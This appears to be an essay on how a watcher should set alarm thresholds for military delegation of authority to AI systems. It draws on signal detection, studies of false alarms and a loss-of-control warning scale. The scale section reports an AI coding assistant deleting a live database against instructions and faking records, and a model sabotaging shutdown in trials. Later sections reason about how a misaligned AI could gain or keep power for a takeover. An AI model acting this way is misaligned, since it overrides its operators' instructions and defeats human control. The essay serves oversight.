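If a miss is 499 times as bad as a false alarm, the watcher should raise the alarm whenever the evidence favors danger. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the watcher should stay silent only when the evidence is at least 20 times more typical of routine steps than of dangerous ones. Unless the evidence separates the two kinds of step very well, this means flagging nearly everything. A watcher with a d′ of 1, for example, would flag more than 99% of routine steps.

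The harm from a miss is the harm that an alarm would have prevented. If nobody would act on the alarm, or the action would not work, then missing a step toward greater autonomy does no extra harm, however terrible the eventual outcome. Giving a legislature the power to suspend a program therefore makes it worthwhile to warn the legislature on weaker evidence.

The unknown base rate matters as much as the relative harm of misses and false alarms. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, a base rate of 1 in 100 would lower the required likelihood ratio from 10 to 2, while a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would raise it to 200.

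People also misjudge the probabilities they put into the rule. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. The officials were heavily overconfident and especially prone to false positives. If they judged military AI the same way, they would raise more alarms than the rule supports, even with the right threshold. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, but someone watching for rare dangers may have to tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance, which is probably much harder to teach.

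### What the two errors cost

A miss can be irreversible. People can withdraw a mistaken alarm, but they might not be able to take power back from an AI system that had seized it. A miss can also delay action until it is harder to take. Once a force relies on a planning system, the staff who used to do the planning may move to other jobs, and other software may come to depend on the system. Withdrawing its authority then becomes hard even if it doesn't resist.

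The threshold should depend on the average harm from a miss across all takeover-relevant steps, most of which may never lead to a takeover. That average is also lower if someone will get a second chance to notice the problem, for instance at a yearly review.

False alarms have several costs, and their size depends on how people respond:

- A force may forgo a lawful defence. If a mistaken alarm delays a system that protects a base, the people on the base remain exposed in the meantime.
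- A rival may feel threatened. A government that publicly accuses another of building a dangerous AI command system may persuade it to hide the program or speed it up.
- Investigators lose time that they could have spent on a more suspicious step, or on ordinary problems such as harm to civilians.
- The watcher may lose credibility with the officials who would have to act on the next alarm. How much false alarms really reduce later responses is a question for experiments and field studies.

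The harm from misses and false alarms is hard to measure afterwards. The National Research Council noted in *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) that intelligence predictions can change the world and so become self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If a ministry responds to an alarm by installing an independent way to cut a system off, and nothing bad follows, critics may call the alarm false and the cutoff a waste. An accusation that drives a rival to delegate decisions to machines faster may look correct later, even though it helped cause what it described.

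### When officials count delay as a risk

The Pentagon has begun recording the risk of delaying or denying approval, which reviewers often overlook. In a memo dated September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials who approve counter-drone requests to treat any delay as an operational risk (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He also ordered a single approval process to cut tested systems' wait for an "authority to operate" from months to days or weeks. In a corrected copy dated November 5, he told senior officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the department's counter-drone task force (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

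Unauthorized drones have flown over US bases in growing numbers, and in January the Defense Department's inspector general published a warning titled *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). A reviewer who delays a safe defence against them does real harm, even if nobody blames the reviewer, and a log of delays makes that harm visible.

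But neither of Vincent's articles mentions a similar log of approvals that turned out badly. If officials must report every denial but not the approvals that cause harm, they have a reason to approve doubtful requests. McClelland cites many experiments in which people shifted their thresholds when the relative costs of misses and false alarms changed. The memo keeps safety reviews, and the task force is to store shared hazard assessments for them, so reviewers still have some information about the risks of approval.

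Most counter-drone systems don't warrant a takeover alarm, for the same reasons that a ship's missile-defence gun doesn't. A false alarm about one could leave a base undefended while barely reducing the risk of takeover, so watchers should usually not raise an alarm.

The same approach extends beyond drones. The department's January AI strategy set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute (Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense). It also made the ability to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release a main criterion for buying them. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth treating barriers, including those in testing and evaluation, as operational risks. A faster approval process for all software would speed up both routine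 and takeover-relevant steps.

Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment is a claim about the cost ratio. If he meant it to cover takeover, then by his view a false alarm is worse than a miss, and at a base rate of 2 in 1,000 an alarm would need a likelihood ratio above 499. But he may have meant more ordinary defects, such as a model that sometimes refuses a lawful order or gives a wrong answer, in which case his claim has little bearing on an alarm about takeover.

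### Whether extreme stakes justify any alarm

The likelihood ratio required to raise an alarm approaches zero as the harm from a miss grows without limit. If a watcher believed that a permanent AI takeover would be so bad that no number of false alarms could outweigh a single miss, evidence would no longer matter, and the watcher would raise the alarm at every step, including updates to payroll software.

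An official could use the same argument against halting a program, since a halt might lose a war and destroy the country, or leave nobody able to stop a rival's misaligned system. If both errors carry unlimited losses, the rule gives no answer. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* criticizes this style of reasoning in US defence policy, saying that officials justify spending by worst cases while ignoring how probable they are and what the defences cost. That criticism applies equally to fear of AI. It does not show that unlikely dangers deserve little attention, because a small chance of an enormous loss can still be the largest item in the calculation.

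Putting finite numbers on the harms makes the disagreement easier to examine. Suppose a takeover would be 10 million times as bad as one false alarm, a typical takeover-relevant step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a takeover, and an alarm would remove a tenth of that chance. A miss is then as bad as 100 false alarms, and the required likelihood ratio is about 5. Someone who thinks a takeover would be 10 billion times as bad would get a ratio of 0.005 and should flag almost everything, but they would have to defend that number and the other two estimates.

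An even better reply is that officials can respond to only so many alarms. Suppose 2 of the 1,000 steps taken in a year are dangerous, and a legislature will investigate only ten. If a watcher with a d′ of 2 reports the ten most suspicious steps, they will include about 0.7 dangerous ones on average. If the watcher instead flags about 690 steps and the legislature picks ten of them at random, it will investigate about 0.03 dangerous ones. Flagging so many steps does worse even if only misses matter. Even if a takeover were a thousand times worse, the same ten steps would look most suspicious.

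That reply is weaker for responses that take almost no effort. If software could log every new permission automatically, without taking up any official's time, there would be little reason to wait for suspicious evidence. Extreme stakes can therefore justify a low-effort response, such as logging, to nearly every step toward autonomy, but they do not by themselves justify halting nearly every program.

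### How fixing one failure can cause the other

Intelligence agencies often adjust their thresholds in response to their last mistake. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in his 1978 article "Analysis, War, and Decision" that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because the usual remedies create new problems as they solve old ones. After a surprise attack, an agency may ask its analysts to assume the worst. This makes it less likely to miss an attack, but the additional false alarms can make leaders less responsive to later warnings. If the agency then demands stronger evidence, the risk of a miss rises again.

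In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not consider it hostile, and the ship's radar did not detect the missiles. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, also in the Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the attack on the Stark probably made commanders in the Gulf readier to fire. He makes a similar suggestion about US intelligence, which missed the attacks of September 11, 2001 and then wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

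Neither pair of events proves that a change of threshold caused the second error, since each case had other causes. McClelland also points out that different parts of an intelligence service can learn opposite lessons. Terrorism analysts learned that they would be blamed more for a miss than for many false alarms, while weapons analysts learned to avoid exaggeration. People watching military AI could split similarly, with safety researchers more afraid of a miss and defence officials more afraid of delay.

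Betts placed much of the blame on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. A warning has to pass the leader's threshold as well as the analyst's. If analysts lower theirs to avoid misses, leaders who notice the extra false alarms may raise their own, and the two changes can cancel out. Watchers can partly avoid this by stating how likely they think the danger is, so leaders do not have to guess how strong the evidence behind an alarm is.

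Better evidence could end the cycle. After a well-publicized mistake, reformers of a military AI watch could ask whether it lacked information about the step toward autonomy or had the information and set the wrong threshold. A single mistake is seldom enough to tell, because a low threshold that is right on average will still produce some embarrassing false alarms, and a strict one will produce some misses.

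### A separate threshold for each response

The responses a watcher might ask for, from a letter to a halt, differ in their costs and benefits, so each can have its own threshold. The table lists four hypothetical responses, each added to the ones above it. The unit is the cost of asking a question about a routine step, and the base rate is again 2 in 1,000. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Extra cost if the step is routine | Extra harm avoided if it is takeover-relevant | Chance of danger required | Likelihood ratio required |
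|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the terms of the authority | 1 | 100 | 1% | 5 |
| Hold an inquiry | 20 | 400 | 5% | 25 |
| Require an independent cutoff | 200 | 2,000 | 9% | 50 |
| Suspend deployment | 2,000 | 4,000 | 33% | 250 |

In this example, a contract term with a likelihood ratio of 20 would justify asking for the terms but fall just short of justifying an inquiry. Suppose the ministry then refused to answer, and such refusals were three times as common for takeover-relevant steps as for routine ones. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, the combined ratio would be 60, which would justify an inquiry and a cutoff. If the ministry instead published terms that ended the authority in a month, the watcher might drop the matter. Smaller responses, such as asking for the terms, are therefore useful partly because they produce evidence for deciding on larger ones.

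Each threshold needs a probability, or at least a verbal grade with a stated probability range. McClelland found that recent unclassified US intelligence estimates often used words such as "could", which nobody can score for accuracy. A warning that a system "could" help a takeover may be true whether the probability is 0.01% or 50%, so it doesn't help a legislature decide whether to write a letter or suspend a program.

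Graded alarms also have weaknesses. Moving up the scale takes time, so skipping straight to a suspension might be justified when a permission would be very hard to withdraw later. Officials may also treat a small response as a substitute for a larger one, for example by announcing an inquiry mainly to put off a decision. A watcher can reduce that risk by saying in advance what evidence would trigger the next response and when the current one must be finished.

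### A scale for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposed a graded warning scale for AI in February 2026. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a Cold War intelligence method called indications and warning, in which analysts list in advance the signs that would suggest a coming attack. Each sign is called an indicator, and documented evidence that it is happening is called an indication.

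The authors chose seven indicators:

- scheming, in which a model secretly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people who operate the model
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorization
- goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that works in training but is wrong in new situations
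- drift, a gradual loss of alignment over the course of use

The severity level depends mainly on how often these behaviors appear, and where.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
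| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different real uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, correction does not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but their examples seem to rule out the lowest two. In one, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records. Because this happened in real use, it would mean at least level 2. They also cite a controlled experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

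The scale partly measures how widely people use AI. If the number of deployed systems grows tenfold and each one misbehaves as often as before, there will be about ten times as many incidents, and the level may rise even though no system has become more dangerous. Reporting the rate of incidents per system alongside the level would help separate wider use from greater danger. The higher levels may also be reached too late to prevent irreversible harm. The paper acknowledges that systems at level 4 may already be in use on a large scale, and that at critical levels people may have too little time to contain them.

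They also write that "even a five percent probability" of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. They do not derive the figure, and they use it to argue for taking the whole category of risk seriously, not as a threshold for any alarm. A 5% threshold would be right if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems low for a permanent catastrophe, at least when the response does little harm if the alarm is false, but it might be too high if the response is to halt a major defence program.

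The framework cites existing scales as models, including the US military's DEFCON levels, Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases. Each DEFCON level corresponds to a degree of military readiness, so a change of level has practical consequences. The loss-of-control scale describes the evidence at each level but does not assign responses to it. A government that adopted the scale would still have to decide what actions level 3 requires.

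The scale tracks how models behave but not how much authority people give them, which is its main gap for monitoring military delegation. The paper quotes a warning that militaries could become so dependent on automation that humans lose meaningful control, but none of its seven indicators measures such dependence. Giving a well-behaved model lasting permission to direct drones and radio links across a region would not raise the level, because the model would have taken nothing without authorization. A coding assistant that deleted a shop's database could raise it, even with no military role.

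Signs of scheming increase the expected harm from missing a takeover-relevant permission, because such a permission is more likely to end in a takeover if the system holding it is misaligned. They do not make a given permission more likely to count as takeover-relevant. If new findings doubled the estimated chance of takeover from such permissions, the expected harm from a miss would double too, and a watcher who had required a likelihood ratio of 10 before raising an alarm should then require only 5.

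## Whether repeated false alarms make people stop responding

Most alarms about takeover-relevant delegation will probably be false, so a watcher needs to know how officials will treat an alarm that follows ten apparently false ones. Axelsson expected security officers to start ignoring such alarms, and Betts had a similar worry about national leaders. Laboratory experiments partly support these concerns, but studies of real warnings have mixed results, and some find no loss of response.

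### The cry-wolf effect, alarm fatigue and normalization

The cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, occurs when people respond less to an alarm because earlier alarms were false. Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond less because there are too many alarms to handle, and true alarms can cause it as easily as false ones. Normalization occurs when a practice or danger comes to seem ordinary, which can happen even if nobody raises an alarm.

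In *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, a British study of the COVID-19 pandemic, people said they had stopped following the rules partly because the government changed them too often to keep up with. The announcements were not false, but their frequency caused alarm fatigue. *Perception of the threat of War in Israel* describes something closer to normalization. Israelis, perhaps reassured by their missile defences, had grown used to rockets and saw them less and less as a personal risk. In the Gaza conflicts of 2009, 2012 and 2014, some civilians were killed or hurt after disregarding safety instructions.

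A legislator might ignore a warning about military AI because the last three were false alarms, which would be the cry-wolf effect. If her staff had 200 unread warnings, the problem would be alarm fatigue. If she had watched a planning system assign drones for five years and no longer thought of this as delegation, the problem would be normalization. More accurate alarms would help with the cry-wolf effect, and sorting alarms by urgency would help with fatigue. Neither would do much about normalization. To counter that, someone monitoring the system needs a dated record of what it was originally allowed to do.

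In real cases, it is harder to tell why people stop responding. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track movement after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly at first, but the response shrank greatly as the war went on. The researchers checked whether people had learned that alerts were often false, and found that the response fell even where the alerts were more informative. They also found no sign that people had switched to underground shelters. People far from home, who could not have been sheltering indoors there, showed the same decline.

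The response was weakest where people had recently spent a long time under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues call this alert fatigue and treat normalization to risk as the same mechanism. They estimate that the alerts prevented 35 to 45% of potential civilian casualties, and that a further 8 to 15% of the casualties later in the period could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. A warning system can therefore become less effective even if false alarms are not the reason.

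### Laboratory experiments

Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, wrote the standard early work on the subject, *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments he told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. But fear is only an indirect measure of response, because a calm person may still take shelter.

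In a 1995 experiment, David Getty, John Swets and colleagues varied a warning's predictive value and timed how fast people reacted. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that people reacted more slowly when the predictive value was lower, and cites similar delays among maritime students and in medical diagnosis. Reacting more slowly may be sensible, since someone with other work should give less priority to an alarm that is usually wrong. The cry-wolf effect is a mistake only if people respond less than the alarm's real predictive value justifies.

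*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the effect with a game about icy roads. The numbers here come from LeClerc's dissertation, which apparently describes the same experiment. Students played a manager who decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid advised the students, using different thresholds for different groups. Some students also saw the probability of freezing.

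The table includes students who saw the probability and students who did not. Compliance is how often students' decisions matched the advice, relative to how often the decisions of students who received no advice would have matched it, so 1.00 means the advice had no effect.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | Freezing nights caught, of 18 | Share of advice to salt that was false | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
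|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 18 | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 16 | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 7 | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false advice became rarer, which fits the cry-wolf effect. Compliance also rose, but only up to a point. The aid with the strictest threshold missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students' decisions matched its advice no more often than if they had never seen it, although they rated it as trustworthy as any other. LeClerc suggests that the misses had begun to reduce compliance. A watcher that stays quiet to protect its reputation could similarly be trusted but have no influence.

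Among students who saw no probabilities, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. But the share of false advice barely differed between those two groups, and ranged only from 53% to 68% across all four. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about alarms that are wrong 98% of the time. In an earlier version of the game, in which almost 60% of the advice to salt was false, students stopped following the aid after only three nights on average.

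### Tornado warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false, according to figures cited in studies of public response. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio. It equals one minus the predictive value and differs from the false-alarm rate.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. In areas where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher, other things being equal. They also found that false alarms added about as many casualties as earlier warnings prevented. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties just by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to issue fewer false alarms.

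This is the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect that leads to deaths, but it is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter measured casualties and did not observe whether people heard a warning or took shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways that their model did not include.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), telephoned 804 residents of counties that had recently had a tornado or a warning, covering 17 events, and asked what they had actually done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The estimate implies that a ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting.

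The people interviewed seemed unaware that false alarms were common. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a 10-point scale, though most of the counties had a false alarm ratio above 50%. People's estimates of how common false alarms were did not predict whether they acted. This is puzzling if the cry-wolf effect works by making people think warnings are unreliable. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result.

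By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. The paper analyzed about 4,000 responses to four online surveys conducted in the southeastern United States in 2016. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings notice more false ones and also respond more.

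When Lim and colleagues asked people how they would behave after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. People also reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Respondents may have given answers that made them look good. The survey also had less chance of detecting an effect because false-alarm ratios were high nearly everywhere, averaging almost 90%. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false.

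### Why the studies disagree

Some of the difference comes from how people learn that an alarm was false. In the road-salting game, students saw the temperature after every decision and paid for needless salt out of their own balance. The weather service has no system for telling the public that a tornado warning was false, so residents form their own impressions. Residents also mean different things by "false alarm". In the telephone survey, 41% described it as a justified warning of something that did not happen, 35% as a warning without good cause, and others as a siren test or a malfunction.

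People with their own evidence may have less need to trust an alarm. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks from 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests they were watching the traffic themselves.

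That result may not extend to much less reliable alarms. In a system covering upper airspace in West Africa, experts judged 313 of 315 such alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). Controllers have much more reason to ignore alerts that are right less than 1% of the time than alerts that are right about half the time.

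The effort and expense of responding also matter. Moving to a basement takes a minute, whereas leaving home before a hurricane can take days and a lot of money. Even so, LeClerc cites field research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. Some residents who ignored hurricane warnings seemed less bothered by past false alarms than by official advice that did not fit their situation.

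Based on these studies, a moderate cry-wolf effect is likely when people quickly learn that an alarm was false, are worse off for having responded, and cannot check the danger themselves. The studies do not support the stronger claim that each false alarm reduces trust by a fixed amount.

### False alarms in national security

In spring 1973, Israel received warnings that Egypt might attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the military chief of staff, took the danger more seriously, and the armed forces began a long period of heightened readiness known as Blue-White. No attack came. That October, when Egypt did prepare to attack, Israel called up its reserves too late.

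The simplest explanation is that the costly spring alert made leaders reluctant to order another. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, encouraged this view in his memoirs, writing that he had staged the spring crisis to deceive Israel and that Moshe Dayan, the Israeli defence minister, later blamed expensive earlier mobilizations for his hesitation in October. But Sadat had good reason to present events as part of a clever plan. If he had intended to attack in May and then postponed the attack, as some historians believe, the spring warning was reasonable when Israel received it.

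The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), puts more weight on Zeira's fixed belief that Egypt would not go to war without weapons it still lacked. Zeira held that belief before the spring alert, so the false alarm cannot have caused it. But the false alarm may have led other people to trust him. He was harder to challenge in October because he had been right in May, although he reached both judgments by much the same reasoning. Watchers therefore face a more specific danger than general weariness with warnings, since an alarm that seems false may increase the influence of whoever dismissed it, even if that person was right by luck.

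The United States had several false warnings of nuclear attack in 1979 and 1980. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live displays as a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip twice generated false missile counts, and bomber crews started their engines. Each time, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack.

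Independent evidence was useful in these incidents because it let the officers reject a false alarm without deciding to distrust the whole system. No real attack followed, so the incidents cannot show whether the crews would have reacted more slowly to one. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote after the 1979 incident that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

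The color-coded terrorism alert that the United States introduced in 2002 had five levels, from green to red, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle one. A constant warning soon gives people no information about the risk on a particular day. The alert also rarely included advice on what to do, and outsiders could seldom check whether a change of color was justified. A government review in 2009 found that many people were indifferent to the system or lacked confidence in it.

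Some people also suspected political motives. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote that cabinet colleagues had pressed him to raise the threat level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political. The colleagues denied it. The level did not change, but the episode shows how an alarm can lose credibility even when nobody knows whether it is true.

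In 2011 the government replaced the colors with alerts that describe a specific threat and have an end date. It issued none for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a lower grade, the bulletin, for threats that did not warrant an alert. The public could learn little from either system about how the danger was changing, because the old one had in effect always been on and the new one had gone unused.

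### Warnings about military AI

People find out within an hour whether a tornado has struck, but they might never find out whether an alarm about military AI was right. After a few years without an incident, most people will probably count a correct alarm about a takeover-relevant permission as false. An alarm about a harmless permission may also go uncorrected, because the terms that would show the permission was harmless are secret. Officials therefore have few outcomes to learn from, and may judge a warning by who issued it and whose interests it serves.

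Warnings about AI takeover are also fairly few, and they come from many researchers, campaign groups, companies and governments. They are unlikely to cause alarm fatigue on their own, but officials also receive warnings about AI and jobs, cyberattacks and civilian harm. If officials treat all of these as coming from one source, a careless forecast by one group can damage the credibility of another that had no part in it. The laboratory studies are a poor guide here because they involve a single aid building up a single track record.

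People have used earlier AI warnings to argue against later ones, though the clearest documented cases do not concern military delegation. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because it feared misuse such as fake news. It released the full version that November and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of later restrictions on AI models have often cited GPT-2 as a model its makers wrongly called too dangerous to release.

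In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that people had predicted one leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind, but competing models were staying close together. This was a fair challenge to anyone who had expected such a lead by then, but a weaker one to people whose forecasts were for 2027 or later. It had even less bearing on the separate claim that delegating a particular task to AI would help a misaligned system.

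People often reply that a warning may fail to come true because it was heeded. OpenAI could say that releasing GPT-2 in stages gave others time to prepare. People make the same argument about the year 2000 computer bug, which caused little disruption after governments and companies had spent heavily on repairs. But some countries that spent much less also had few serious problems, so at least part of the spending may have been unnecessary.

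Claiming that a warning worked requires evidence about what happened where nobody acted. If ten ministries received a warning and four restricted the system, a watcher could look for trouble in the other six. For takeover, this would seldom settle much, because the danger may be rare or may come later. A watcher should therefore say at the start what they expect to happen if nobody responds, and by when. Otherwise, they can excuse any failed prediction by saying the warning worked.

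Normalization is probably a greater threat to warnings about military AI autonomy than the cry-wolf effect. Armed forces give AI systems new tasks every month, nearly always without a catastrophe, and each new task makes the next look more familiar. Egypt's exercises near the Suez Canal before the 1973 war had a similar effect on Israeli analysts. This could happen even if the people giving the warnings had never raised a false alarm.

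### Keeping an alarm credible

Fear of the cry-wolf effect can cause misses. In *'Deaf Ears'*, Mackie (2016) writes that agencies may delay flood and bushfire warnings or play down the danger because they worry the public will tire of the message. Since the evidence for the effect is mixed, someone monitoring military AI autonomy has better options than staying quiet.

Stating the probability of danger is the best-supported option. In the road-salting game, adding the chance of freezing to advice based on the 20% threshold raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a decision from about $1,050 to $991. Trust also rose, though the statistical evidence for that increase was weaker. LeClerc found that these gains were much larger than any from reducing false advice.

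A stated probability also lets people judge a series of false alarms fairly. Suppose a watcher says that each of its alarms has a 2% chance of being correct. If the alarms are independent, the first ten will all be false 82% of the time, so such a run barely counts against the watcher. If the watcher had claimed 15%, the first ten would all be false only 20% of the time, and officials could reasonably begin to doubt the claim.

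Small probabilities can also discourage people from acting. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who saw that the chance of freezing was about 17 to 23% salted roads less often than students who saw only a temperature, even though salting was the better choice. A 2% chance that an AI permission is dangerous might seem even smaller. It would help to state the recommended action alongside the number and explain why a small chance is enough to justify a small request.

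If the base rate is 0.2%, a watcher could also say that the step is ten times as likely to be dangerous as a typical one. LeClerc notes that in medicine such comparisons encourage precaution, but sometimes too much of it. Giving the absolute probability of 2% alongside the comparison would reduce the risk of excessive precaution.

Explaining errors probably helps too. LeClerc cites research on car warning systems that found people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognize the cause. Many people in the tornado survey distinguished a reasonable warning that did not come true from one that had no basis. An explanation is more convincing if it comes with a fix that prevents a repeat. After the missile-warning failures, for example, the US military built a separate test site so that test data could not reach the live system again.

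A watcher whose word search had wrongly flagged the Autonomous Warfare Command memo could likewise publish the mistake and change the search rule. Early mistakes deserve particular care because, in one of LeClerc's experiments, students who first saw inaccurate forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved.

Alarms should also expire. An alarm about a planning system might lapse after six months unless the watcher renews it with current evidence. Each alarm could then go into a public record as confirmed, withdrawn or unresolved, so that one nobody could check counts as neither a success nor a failure. Officials might read a lapsed alarm as an all-clear while the system still has the permission that prompted the alarm. The watcher could therefore ask before the end date whether the permission is still in force, and publish the answer or the refusal to give one.

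## Standing authority compared with authority for a single mission

How long a permission lasts might help a watcher tell steps relevant to an AI takeover from routine ones. Standing authority lasts until someone withdraws it, while authority for a single mission ends with a stated task, place or period. A misaligned AI would probably have more use for standing authority. But simple weapons have operated under standing authority for decades without bringing a takeover any closer, so a watcher also has to look at what the authority allows.

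### The argument and its weak points

The argument for watching standing authority has four steps:

1. A misaligned AI that could plan would try to take control when it expected to succeed, which might be months or years after people gave it its powers.
2. To use a power at that moment, it must still hold the power or be able to get it back.
3. Mission-scoped authority lapses. The system would then need a new permission, and each request would give people a chance to refuse.
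4. Standing authority therefore helps such a system more than the same powers granted for one mission, so it should be more common in takeover-relevant steps than in routine ones.

The first step assumes that the system cannot influence when it next receives power. A planning system that proposes missions might do so by recommending a large operation at a time that suits it. A single mission can also be long enough to give the system an opportunity, since permission "until the end of hostilities" could last for years.

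The third step assumes that a system can no longer act once its permission lapses, which is true only if something enforces the lapse. An expired order would not by itself stop a misaligned system whose passwords still worked and whose radio links were still open. Running out of fuel, by contrast, would stop a drone from flying regardless of its software. An unenforced end date could still help a little. Soldiers and other machines carry out a system's instructions partly on the assumption that it is authorized, and an instruction that arrived after the end date might lead someone to question it.

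The fourth step also needs a claim about routine steps, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Most software has standing authority. Nobody renews a payroll program's permission each month, and a system that schedules repairs usually runs until someone replaces it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of takeover-relevant steps and 60% of routine ones involve standing authority. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so with a base rate of 2 in 1,000, a step with standing authority would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being takeover-relevant.

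On the same numbers, mission-scoped authority is more informative than standing authority. It would appear in 10% of takeover-relevant steps and 40% of routine ones, so finding it would cut the chance of danger by three-quarters, to about 1 in 2,000. A watcher might therefore use the length of a permission mainly to set aside steps that are probably routine, provided that the permission really does expire on its end date.

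### Five parts of standing authority

The phrase "standing authority" covers several facts that a watcher can check separately, at least where the terms are public:

- Duration. Does the permission have an end date, or end with a particular event? Does a timer, an expiring password or a limited fuel supply enforce the end?
- Renewal. Who decides whether the permission continues, and what happens if that person does nothing? A renewal protects people much less if the official relies on the system's own reports about how well it has performed.
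- Limits on area and targets. Where may the system act and against what, and can it change those limits itself?
- Power to start action. Does the system wait for an event that people have specified in advance, or may it decide for itself that the time has come to act?
- Withdrawal. Who can take the permission back, how quickly, and by a route that the system doesn't control? Could the force still do the work afterwards?

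Two permissions that last equally long can differ greatly on the other four parts. For example, a base commander might let a system operate the gate cameras and reassign guards indefinitely. Both permissions are standing authority, but only the second lets the system direct armed people.

### Weapons and nuclear forces that have held it

The US Navy put the Phalanx gun into service in 1980. In automatic mode, its radar detects fast objects approaching the ship, and the gun tracks them and fires without human approval. This permission to fire lasts until the crew changes the mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, the metallic strips that ships release to confuse missiles, and some of the rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri. The error was dangerous, but it gave the gun no lasting power over anyone.

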